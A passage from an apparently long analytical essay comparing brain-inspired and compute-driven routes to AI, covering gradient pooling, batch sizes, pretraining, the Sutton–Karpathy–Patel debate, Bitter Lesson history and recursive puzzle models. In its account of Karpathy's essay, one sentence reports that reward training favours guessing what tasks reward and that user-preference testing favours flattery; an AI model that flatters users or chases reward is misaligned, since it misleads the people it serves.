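Hinton's other argument is that identical digital networks can learn from one another directly. Suppose three copies of a network read three different texts. Each copy computes a gradient, which measures how fast the error would grow if each weight increased. For one weight, currently 0.500, the copies calculate +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, so lowering it would reduce the error on the first two texts but increase it on the third. The average is +0.1, and all three copies subtract a small part of it, say a hundredth, which gives 0.499. After they do the same for every other weight, the copies are still identical and each has learned from all three texts.

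In general, *n* copies with gradients *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g*<sub>*n*</sub> all replace each weight *w* with

*w* − η(*g*<sub>1</sub> + … + *g*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*n*,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton says this sharing is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. By 2025 he was describing digital networks as millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

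The difference in bandwidth is even larger. A sentence carries about 100 bits of information. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 16 trillion bits to share, equivalent to 160 billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds without stopping would need about 25,000 years to say them all. A network link that carries 400 billion bits a second, which is common in large data centres, can transfer the same amount in 40 seconds. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton gives a lower estimate of about one bit for each of a trillion connections, which still equals ten billion sentences.

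These figures exaggerate how much knowledge the copies exchange. When a copy reads a sentence, its whole update follows from that sentence and from weights the other copies already have, so it could send them the 100-bit sentence and they could compute the same update. The larger message mainly saves them the work of processing the text. This matters a great deal in pretraining, where every machine can already access the text and computation is what takes time.

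Copies can also share recordings of what they have seen and done, but Genewein and colleagues caution that watching another's decisions is not always enough to learn to make one's own. A driver might brake because of ice that the car's camera doesn't show. A system trained on the recording will learn that braking and ice go together. When it later brakes for some other reason, it may treat its own braking as evidence that the road is icy.

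### Where extra copies stop helping

Copies can average their weights or gradients in this way only if they have the same design and nearly the same weights. Two networks trained separately may both learn to recognise a beak, but one may do it with its twelfth unit and the other with its nine-hundredth. Averaging their weights would mix unrelated features and usually ruin both. Networks that differ this much have to learn from each other's outputs, as mortal machines do.

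Even identical copies give diminishing returns. A gradient calculated from a few examples is a rough guide to the best direction for the network as a whole. Averaging over more examples removes much of the random error, but once the direction is accurate, further examples only confirm it. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, described where this happens. A batch is the set of examples that contributes to one update. They found that the number of updates needed to reach a given level of performance is roughly

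*S*<sub>min</sub>(1 + *B*<sub>crit</sub>/*B*),

where *B* is the batch size, *S*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of updates that would do with unlimited examples, and *B*<sub>crit</sub> is the critical batch size.

Suppose the critical batch size is 1,000 examples. Training with batches of 100 takes 11 times the minimum number of updates, while training with batches of 1,000 takes twice the minimum, so ten times as many copies make training 5.5 times as fast. Going from batches of 10,000 to 100,000, well beyond the critical size, also takes ten times as many copies but reduces the number of updates by only about 8 percent, so almost all the extra work is wasted.

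The limit is less severe for the most capable systems, because the critical batch size grows as a network improves and tends to be larger for harder tasks. Researchers have used batches of tens of thousands of examples for recognising images and millions for the video game Dota 2. Thousands of copies can therefore usefully work together to train a large model, but each update must follow the one before it, so adding copies cannot reduce training time below a certain minimum.

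A physicist raises a different objection in *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, an article in the Korean online newspaper OhmyNews whose title asks whether AI copies really learn and share instantly. Hinton has compared digital copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. The physicist replies that the chatbots people use don't learn this way, since their weights stay fixed in use. They seem to learn because the software stores earlier messages and feeds them back into the model, while the weights mostly don't change until the next version. This fairly corrects the idea of a worldwide mind that grows with every conversation, but it doesn't undermine the case for building on digital strengths, because companies do pool gradients when they build a model.

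The article also questions whether copies are truly identical. Chips round off their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and two copies of a model may give slightly different answers. Hinton's word "exactly" is therefore too strong for how the copies run, though not for the stored weights. Engineers can make the copies match again by reloading the same file. The physicist also worries that one server might need to raise a weight while another needs to lower it. Averaging already handles this conflict, which also arises between examples when a single network learns alone.

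The more serious limitation is how little each copy learns from each experience. Hinton told Mounk that a brain has about 100 trillion connections but lives for only about two billion seconds, while the largest language models have about a trillion connections and trillions of examples. Backpropagation is good at packing a great deal of experience into relatively few connections. The brain has many connections and little experience, and Hinton accepts that it may use a different method that learns faster from limited data. Pooling makes up for slow learning only when the copies have enough different experiences to share. If only three people have ever had a disease, a thousand copies of a model have the same three cases to study as a single copy.

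The strengths of digital computers can shorten the path to artificial intelligence if engineers have a learning method that keeps improving with more data and computation. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues from the history of AI that such methods eventually outperform others. But researchers who borrow from human cognition can use most of the same equipment. LeCun's V-JEPA, for example, also learns by backpropagation on digital chips. Digital hardware therefore favours building on digital strengths over borrowing from human cognition only if the best ways of using that hardware differ from the way people think.

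### Whether a narrow channel helps

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thinks high bandwidth could be a handicap. People can communicate only a tiny fraction of what they think. As Genewein and colleagues summarise his argument, this limit forces people to build detailed internal models of the world and of one another, and to form abstractions that make short messages possible. "The bridge is unsafe" can stop a lorry driver because the driver already knows about bridges, weight and the speaker's likely reasons for saying it. Machines that could exchange every measurement of the bridge would have less need for the concept of safety. Lawrence suggests they might never learn such concepts, or might form very different ones.

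He measures the difference by the embodiment factor, his term for the ratio of internal processing to the rate of input and output. LeCun roughly estimates that the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. Speech carries about 40 bits a second, so the brain performs about 250 trillion operations for every bit spoken. A data-centre chip with a 400-gigabit link performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 2,500 for every bit it can send. Even if the estimate for the brain is wrong by a factor of a thousand, people have far more opportunity and need than computers to think before they communicate.

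If Lawrence is right, engineers who make full use of digital bandwidth could be taking a longer path, because their machines would lack a pressure that helped produce human understanding. But limits other than communication can also force a learner to compress. A language model has too few weights to store all its training text word for word, so it has to find regularities that cover many cases. By Hinton's figures, the brain is under less of this pressure because it has connections to spare. Engineers can also create a bottleneck on purpose, as LeCun did with the summaries in V-JEPA.

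Genewein and colleagues observe that large models trained on human data seem able, at least to some degree, to understand human abstractions and reason with them, though the researchers think it is unclear whether this overcomes the problem. The models could learn these abstractions rather than invent them because people had already compressed their experience into words to communicate it through a narrow channel.

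## The case for learning from what people have written

Today's leading AI systems get most of their knowledge from human writing. Over thousands of years, people have worked out which differences matter, which explanations hold up and which plans tend to fail, and they have written much of it down. A network that learns to reproduce this writing starts from those results instead of having to discover them itself.

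Human writing has also been cheap for developers. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what they would have spent if they had hired people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. It assumes that the writers type 30 words a minute, without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Ten trillion words would then cost about $21 billion. For every model, the writing would have cost at least ten times as much as the training, and for GPT-4 about 300 times as much. Even these figures are probably far too low, because by the same method the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, while its fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million before printing.

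Kandpal and Raffel use the estimate to argue that developers should pay the writers. It also helps explain why output imitation advanced so quickly. Developers collected most of the text from the public web for almost nothing, so they started with billions of dollars' worth of other people's work. This advantage may shrink, because some publishers now charge for their text and others have sued.

### What next-word prediction teaches

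Pretraining penalises the model according to the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. This penalty, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is zero if the model was certain of the right word, and it rises by one bit each time the probability halves. For a passage of *T* words, the average loss is

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*w*<sub>*t*</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

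where *p* is the probability the model gave to word number *t* after seeing all the words before it, and Σ adds up the results for every word from the first to the last. Real models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.

Suppose a model has to predict the last word of "The train left at 9:40, took 35 minutes and arrived at 10:15", where each time counts as one word. If it has learned only that a time comes next, it must spread its guesses over the 720 minutes of a twelve-hour clock, for a loss of about 9.5 bits. If it has also learned that trains usually arrive within two hours, it can narrow the choice to 120 times and reduce the loss to 6.9 bits. If it can add 35 minutes to 9:40, it might give the right answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.15 bits.

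Sentences that give a departure time, a journey length and an arrival time don't teach arithmetic, but a model can't predict many of them without doing the sum or something equivalent. Memorising the answers would mean storing 86,400 combinations of departure time and journey length, while a rule for addition needs far fewer weights. Other abilities also reduce prediction error. For example, keeping track of what a character in a novel believes makes it easier to predict how that character will answer a question.

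Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Whoever wrote about the train may have read the arrival time off the station clock, but the model has to work it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in 2023 to argue that training on human text does not limit a system to human ability.

This pressure produces an ability only if the ability lowers the loss enough to matter and gradient descent can find it. Long multiplication is rare in ordinary writing, which helps explain why language models got it wrong for years. Low loss can also require reproducing mistakes. If a child's homework is full of wrong sums, the best prediction of the next answer may be another wrong one. A pretrained model can therefore have an ability that it doesn't use reliably, and developers have to train it further to bring that ability out.

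### Karpathy's substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, sees pretraining mainly as a solution to the cold start problem. A network that has to learn by trial and error from random weights hardly ever does anything worth rewarding. Karpathy ran into this problem on Universe, an OpenAI project where he worked on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the project came far too early, because agents that press keys almost at random get too few rewards to learn from. Developers now train agents for the same kind of work, but they start with a language model.

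People who want machines to learn purely from experience often point out that animals do, but Karpathy (2025) argues in *Animals vs Ghosts* that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes because evolution has prepared its brain. It would not get far by twitching its muscles at random until something worked. Engineers are not going to rerun evolution, but they can prepare a model by pretraining it on data from the internet, which is why Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution".

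Patel found a weakness in this comparison. He put the human genome at about three gigabytes, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome therefore has about one bit for every 4,000 connections, so genes cannot specify what a person will know. Unlike pretraining, which supplies knowledge, evolution seems to have found a learning algorithm.

Karpathy accepted much of this, but he told Patel that pretraining both stores knowledge and builds general procedures, such as the ability to pick up a new pattern from a few examples in the user's message. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep these procedures, which he calls the cognitive core. He suspects that models rely too much on recall and do worse when a task resembles nothing on the internet. His answer defends part of the analogy, but the knowledge and the procedures develop together in the same weights,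 so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

Karpathy calls the products of this training ghosts, meaning imperfect replicas distilled from human documents. His second essay, *The space of minds*, compares the pressures that shaped animals and language models. Animals had to survive in a dangerous physical world, often in groups, which favoured fear, curiosity and skill at reading others. Text prediction gives a language model its basic behaviour, which is to imitate almost any kind of writer. Reinforcement learning then favours guessing what a task will reward, and companies' tests of which version attracts the most users favour flattery.

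An animal that fails at one vital task may die, so evolution selected for broad competence. Karpathy thinks language models have uneven abilities because no single failure eliminates them. If he is right, the gaps should close on tasks that developers add to training and last longer on others. He thinks more training might make the models more like animals, but they could also remain as different from animals as aeroplanes are from birds.

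### Sutton's objections

*Animals vs Ghosts* was a response to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Many developers cite his *The Bitter Lesson* in support of larger language models, but Sutton does not think language models are the right place to start. In a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he objected that these models have no goal. Following the AI pioneer John McCarthy, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that predicting the next word is a goal. Sutton answered that it doesn't count, because the predictions don't influence which words arrive. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies that the goals need not be the system's own, since a servant can be intelligent too.

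Sutton's next objection is that text provides no ground truth, an independent way to tell whether an answer is right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can test any advice people give it. Text records only what somebody said. Sutton concludes that pretraining cannot even provide a useful first guess, because a guess has to be about something that could turn out true or false.

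Sutton also denies that language models have a model of the world. He says they predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and don't change when events surprise them. This is too strong as a description of pretraining. Text also records events, such as a train's arrival time, and when the model predicts one wrongly, training changes its weights. But these records show what followed from other people's actions, and a system that learns only from them can make the same mistake as a self-driving car that treats its own braking as evidence of ice. Sutton's claim that the models don't change is more accurate for models in use, whose weights normally stay fixed whatever happens.

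His last argument is that imitation isn't basic to natural learning. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any example to copy, and "Squirrels don't go to school." Patel countered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work. Nobody in the Arctic could reason out every step of hunting a seal and preparing it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but considers this a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

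Evidence that infants imitate is mixed. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, but in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported no such copying in 106 infants. Older children clearly imitate, but Karpathy agrees with Sutton that their imitation differs from pretraining. A child who watches someone use a spoon has to discover the right muscle movements, whereas a language model receives the exact output it should have produced.

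However, the fact that squirrels don't learn from text counts against a machine that does only if the machine has to learn as squirrels do. Sutton doesn't apply that standard consistently himself, since his plan combines a way of learning taken from animals with an ability that no animal has. He told Patel that a digital mind could learn about the world once and then serve as the starting point for its copies, so they wouldn't each need a childhood. He expects this to save much more than learning from people would.

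### Imitation as a first stage

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, an October 2025 reply, Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning belong on one continuum. Next-word prediction is like reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts one word and a better prediction earns a higher reward.

The mathematics supports him up to a point. Suppose a model picks a word at random according to its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the word matches the text. If the right word has probability *p*, the expected reward is also *p*. Pretraining uses the gradient of log *p*, and the gradient of *p* is that gradient multiplied by *p*. Both methods push the weights in the same direction, but the push from the reward is only *p* times as strong. For a word with a probability of one in a thousand, it is a thousandth as strong. Imitation learns faster because the model is shown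 the right word, whereas a failed guess tells it only that one word was wrong. Sutton's distinction still holds, because the model's choice doesn't affect what it reads next under either method.

Patel thinks the important question is whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later. By 2025 language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and could write working applications. Reinforcement learning contributed to both, but he argues that it could not have done so from scratch. A pretrained model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts gives reinforcement learning something to reward. An untrained model, choosing at random among 50,000 word fragments, would have about one chance in 10<sup>47</sup> of producing a particular phrase just ten fragments long. This rules out blind guessing, but not every way of learning without human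 text.

Sutton had told Patel that starting from human knowledge always turned out badly, because researchers became attached to it and lost to methods that scaled better. Patel borrows a comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel from Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder. The supply will run out, but no society could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it practised against itself, and it became superhuman at Go. AlphaZero, which used no human games, later surpassed it.

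Patel concedes that language models learn too little from each experience, depend on a limited supply of human data and don't keep learning while in use. If they reach AGI first, he expects that the systems they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. He also notes that developers began with pure imitation and added goals afterwards, the opposite order from evolution, which produced animals that learn from reward and can choose when to imitate. In 2025 he acknowledged that the developers' approach might not work.

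Events have favoured Patel on this point, and Sutton now accepts part of it. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones, and that generative models alone lack the evaluation step. But he counts AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs, and the programming agent Claude Code among the systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery", because proofs can be formally checked and programs can be tested. Claude Code runs on a language model pretrained on human writing. So a system that starts by imitating people can get the feedback Sutton considers essential, at least where such checks exist.

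Each man has since become more confident in his own approach. Sutton said in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, in October 2026, that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. A month later, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He based this partly on AI's progress in fields where answers can be verified, which is evidence for imitation followed by practice rather than imitation alone.

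They also need to know how long the supply of human-written text will last. In a July 2026 speech, Sutton said developers had used up many of the high-quality sources (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, on the Chinese business news site Yicai). A year earlier, Kandpal and Raffel had written that training sets contained only a small fraction of the text on the internet. Both can be right, since much of the remaining text may be poor. But training sets were doubling every eight months, and at that rate they would outgrow even a supply a hundred times their size in less than five years.

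### Human knowledge in the training data

Many developers regard language models as the best example of the general methods that *The Bitter Lesson* favours over human knowledge. Sutton told Patel that he wasn't sure they were, because they use massive computation but also a lot of human knowledge.

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Anna Rogers (2026) argues that the usual story overlooks how researchers still supply human knowledge, now as training data instead of rules written into their programs. Her slides for the conference quote the speech-recognition pioneer Frederick Jelinek: "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up." Even without the linguist's rules, the system still needed examples of people speaking.

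Rogers thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled people. A program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which positions to practise and get equally reliable information from each. But people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Larger models need more text, so scaling has increased the dependence on human knowledge. Developers also choose training text to improve scores on particular tests. Rogers compares this to early AI, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern, whereas programmers then wrote hundreds of patterns by hand.

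People continue to add knowledge to language models after pretraining. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement learning environments, where models practice tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Karpathy notes that engineers also adjust the mixture of these environments. He calls language models bitter-lesson systems only in a practical sense, compared with much of what came before.

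Rogers argues that text written by models does not remove the dependence on people, because it can improve form but not content. A model can produce thousands of summaries that teach another model what a summary looks like, but the facts in them still have to come from people. This is convincing for facts about the world, such as who won an election. It is less convincing where a program can check the result, because a model that finds a new valid proof has added something that its training text did not contain. Rogers allows for this by limiting her claim to fields where human knowledge is a large part of what the system must model, and she excludes fields that involve only physics or abstract logic.

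### Who can claim language models

Pretraining draws more on digital strengths than on human-style cognition, because it depends on fast reading, exact copying and pooled learning. Engineers working on machine translation developed the transformer without needing a psychological theory of how people understand a sentence.

But the method alone doesn't explain the success. Universe also used digital hardware and a general learning method, yet it failed at tasks that agents built on language models can now do. It had far less computing power, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, Karpathy attributed the failure to the agents' lack of useful representations, which human text later supplied.

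That lets supporters of the human-cognition route count the material in their favor, but their claim is weaker than it may appear, because copying what people wrote is not the same as copying how they think. They could argue instead that developers copied how humanity accumulates knowledge, with each generation learning from the last. Like Henrich's hunters, language models acquire skills that no individual could have invented. But an apprentice hunter needs far fewer words to learn than the trillions used to train a language model.

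Language models are therefore best described as a success for digital computation applied to human knowledge. They are good evidence that a builder can get very far without first explaining human thought, but much weaker evidence that digital strengths would have been enough without people's writing, because the most capable general systems all started from that writing.

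## Whether designs taken from human thought survive more computing power

Engineers who borrow a design from human thought may get good results at first, but a funder also needs to know whether that design will still be the best choice after ten years of cheaper computing. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of AI that it usually won't be. People on both sides of the dispute overstate his argument when they cite the essay.

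### What Sutton claimed

Sutton's main claim is that general methods that take advantage of computation have proved the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. When computing power is fixed, researchers do well to program in what people know about the problem. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

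He describes a four-step pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. Later, progress levels off, and the added knowledge can even hinder further progress. Finally, a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which puts more computation into search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

In the second step of his argument, Sutton accepts that human knowledge helps. He makes no general claim about data. He mentions large training sets when he discusses speech recognition, but he doesn't say that more data is always better or that the data should come from people. The essay therefore cannot settle the dispute over whether language models are an example of the lesson.

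"The Bitter Lesson" argues against only part of the human-cognition route. Sutton writes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run," and his examples are theories about what minds contain, such as ideas of space, objects and other agents. This counts against programming in the start-up software that Lake and colleagues described, but not against copying the way a brain learns, because Sutton wants machines that can make discoveries as people do.

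### Chess, speech and vision

Early chess programmers had so little computing power that their programs could examine only selected moves, as people do. Alex Bernstein's program, which ran on an IBM computer in 1957, considered seven plausible moves at each turn and looked four turns ahead. That made 7<sup>4</sup>, or 2,401, final positions, and took about eight minutes. A year later, Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw described a program that proposed moves to serve goals such as protecting the king. The most human-like program was probably David Wilkins's PARADISE, published in 1980. It recognised patterns, formed plans and checked them by examining only tens or hundreds of positions, about as many as a master does. However, it handled only positions with sharp tactics.

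The strongest chess programs moved away from the human approach of considering only plausible moves. In 1973 a team at Northwestern University made its program consider every legal move instead. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. Go programs followed the same course about twenty years later.

Deep Blue still contained a lot of human knowledge. It judged positions by about 8,000 features, which its engineers had chosen and tuned with a grandmaster's help, and it used a library of openings. Its victory shows that massive search beat human-style selection of moves, but not that search could have won without human knowledge.

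Chess later produced a result that fits *The Bitter Lesson* less well. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* contrasts Leela, which started with only the rules and learned by playing an enormous number of games, with Stockfish, whose developers had refined its search by hand. Leela evaluated positions better. Stockfish's developers then added a neural network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest, and Stockfish overtook Leela. So careful engineering can beat a larger network. But Stockfish examines millions of positions a second, which no person does, so its success supports building on digital strengths rather than copying human thought.

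In 1971, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded several teams to build speech recognition systems that could understand sentences from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. HWIM, which relied on rules about phonetics, words and grammar, misunderstood 56 percent of its test sentences, while Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, misunderstood 5 percent. Harpy stored the possible pronunciations of all allowed sentences in one large network and searched for the path that best matched the sound. The result is weaker evidence against relying on human knowledge than Sutton's account suggests, because people had also written Harpy's grammar and pronunciations, and HWIM had to handle a much less restricted language.

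Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM relied more fully on statistics. Given a recording *A*, its systems looked for the sequence of words *W* with the highest value of

*P*(*A* | *W*) × *P*(*W*).

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. "A ripe pear" and "a ripe pair" sound the same, so the first factor is the same for both. But if "a ripe pear" is fifty times as common in a collection of text, the system chooses it without needing a hand-written rule about fruit.

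By the mid-1980s, IBM's Tangora could take dictation with a vocabulary of 20,000 words if the speaker paused between words. In 1988 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, which used similar statistics, recognised 96 percent of words in continuous speech from people it had never heard, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and a restrictive grammar. Without the grammar, it recognised 71 percent. Neural networks later took over the acoustic modelling, and in 2011 they cut the error rate on a standard set of telephone conversations from 23.6 to 16.1 percent.

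The clearest figures come from computer vision, where for years engineers described images with features they had designed themselves. The best known, SIFT, finds distinctive spots in a picture and divides the area around each into 16 squares. For each square it records how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions, giving 128 numbers per spot. A separate program then learned to classify pictures from these numbers.

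In the ImageNet competition, each program had five guesses at what a photograph showed. In 2011 the best system with hand-made features missed 25.8 percent of the time. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet, which learned its own features, missed 15.3 percent, while its nearest rival missed 26.2 percent. Training AlexNet took five or six days on two graphics cards. By 2015 the best network missed 3.6 percent. Andrej Karpathy had tested himself on the same task and missed 5.1 percent.

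Engineers no longer program vision systems to search for edges, an idea Sutton says has been discarded, but the systems still learn to detect edges. Many of the detectors in AlexNet's first layer responded to edges at particular angles, much like cells in the visual cortex. The engineers had been right that edges matter, but training produced better ways to use them.

### Convolution and recurrence

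AlexNet also depended on convolution, the layout borrowed from the visual cortex. A unit connected to every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 150,528 weights. A convolutional unit connected to a patch of 11 by 11 pixels needs 363, and the same weights are used across the whole image, so the network doesn't have to learn separately to recognise a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right. Sutton lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems kept.

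In 2020 Google researchers compared this borrowed design, the convolutional network, with a transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of how pictures are arranged. The transformer was worse at classifying images after training on 1.3 million photographs, but slightly better when it first trained on 300 million. However, a Google DeepMind team reported in 2023 that convolutional networks, which engineers had adopted more than thirty years earlier, could still match transformers at very large scale, given a similar amount of computation.

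Recurrent networks did not last as well. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a running state with each one. In The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano argues that this is much closer to the brain than a transformer is, because the brain also encodes time and recent events in its ongoing activity. A transformer has no such state and receives the whole text again at each step, with a label for each word's position. Its "attention" has little to do with attention in psychology and depends on multiplying two sets of activities together, which would be awkward for neurons to do.

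The running state made recurrent networks hard to train. To learn from a word 100 steps back, the error signal has to pass through every step in between. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, less than 0.003 percent of it is left, and if each step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. A transformer connects the two words directly. It can also process all the words of a training text at once, whereas a recurrent network of the usual kind has to finish each step before starting the next, which leaves much of a parallel chip idle.

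The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer tested two versions. The smaller one scored 27.3 on a standard test of English–German translation, where higher is better. Google's recurrent system had scored 24.6 after about seven times as much computation. The recurrent design is more brain-like, but it did worse because it made poor use of digital hardware, which is close to Sutton's argument. But Buonomano also notes that researchers are looking at recurrent designs again, such as Mamba, because of the energy that transformers use. Nvidia's Nemotron-H language models, released in 2025, use attention in only about 8 percent of their layers and Mamba in many of the others. These newer designs are not especially brain-like either, because digital computers allow operations that neurons may not be able to perform.

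### When a general method catches up

A simple model shows why both sides can point to real successes. Suppose that a method designed around human thinking has an error of 0.5·*C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is the amount of computation, while a general method has an error of *C*<sup>−0.15</sup>. With one unit of computation, the human-designed method has an error of 0.5 and the general method an error of 1. The general method improves faster, and the two are equal when

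0.5·*C*<sup>−0.05</sup> = *C*<sup>−0.15</sup>, so *C*<sup>0.1</sup> = 2 and *C* = 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

If available computation grows fourfold a year, this takes five years, and both errors are then about 0.35. After ten years, the general method's error is 0.125, half the other method's error.

Which route is shorter depends on how low the error has to be. The human-designed method reaches an error of 0.4 in 3.2 years, compared with 4.4 for the general method, but it takes 23 years to reach 0.1, compared with 11. A funder who compares results in any of the first five years will see the human-designed method ahead, even if the goal is an error well below the level at which the general method overtakes it.

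The date of the crossing depends heavily on the exponents. If the general method's exponent is 0.10 instead of 0.15, it needs about a million units of computation to catch up, and the crossing takes ten years instead of five. Researchers can estimate these exponents only by training systems of several sizes, and the results from small systems may not hold for large ones. Slower growth in computation also delays the crossing, so the original example takes ten years if computation only doubles each year.

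If an idea borrowed from human thought halves the error at every scale, it keeps its advantage however much computing power becomes available. Convolution may come close to this, whereas hand-written chess plans improved more slowly than competing methods as computing power grew. Sutton's history therefore gives funders a reason to ask how a design improves with scale, but they can't use it to predict how a new one will.

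### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The clearest recent test of a brain-inspired design began in June 2025, when *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a small network for solving puzzles, including those of ARC-AGI-1. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM had 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 tasks, without pretraining on text. It solved 40.3 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high.

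Wang and colleagues said HRM's design was inspired by the brain, in which some regions work on slower timescales than others. HRM has a slow module, meant for planning, and a fast one, meant for detailed work. The fast module updates its state twice, then the slow module updates once using the result, and the pair repeats this cycle. An outer loop runs the whole procedure up to 16 times, each time starting from the previous round's final state.

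ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested which parts of HRM mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32 percent of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2 percent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the team replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM, even though HRM used more computation. The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Going from one round to two during training added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.

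ARC Prize also found that HRM does not infer a new rule as a person does. When it solves a puzzle, it receives the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, but not the example pairs. It has already trained on those pairs, including up to 1,000 altered versions with the colours swapped or the grids turned. It stored what it learned in its weights and the code, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose code it has never trained on. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, count about 449 million adjustable numbers in the codes, which the figure of 27 million leaves out.

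*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) presented a simpler version of HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM replaces HRM's two modules with a single network of 7 million weights and drops the biological justification. It still has two states, now interpreted as the current answer and the working that led to it. TRM solved 44.6 percent of ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved 7.8 percent, compared with 5.0 percent for HRM. The paper won first place in the competition's paper awards (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

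One of HRM's brain-like features turned out to reduce accuracy. Its designers sent the error signal back through only the last step of each module, partly because they thought a brain could plausibly learn that way. When Jolicoeur-Martineau tested this shortcut in TRM, the model solved 56.5 percent of very hard sudokus. It solved 87.4 percent when the error signal went back through a full cycle of steps.

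TRM still depends on the puzzle codes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM solved no puzzles when given a blank or random code. TRM scored almost 11 points higher with a vote among its answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle than with a single attempt.

Work in 2026 has mostly confirmed that the separate planner is unnecessary. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a recurrent transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM at sudoku, while networks that did not repeatedly revise their answer did much worse. The two modules also didn't keep to their intended roles. The slow one held the developing solution in sudoku, but in mazes the fast one held most of the route. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, found that neither separate modules nor a shared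 one was consistently better across several kinds of problem. They got larger gains from controlling how much the state could change at each step.

The idea of different speeds has held up better. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, use a single state *s*, a list of numbers, and update each one by the rule

*s* ← (1 − *a*)*s* + *a* × (the network's new output).

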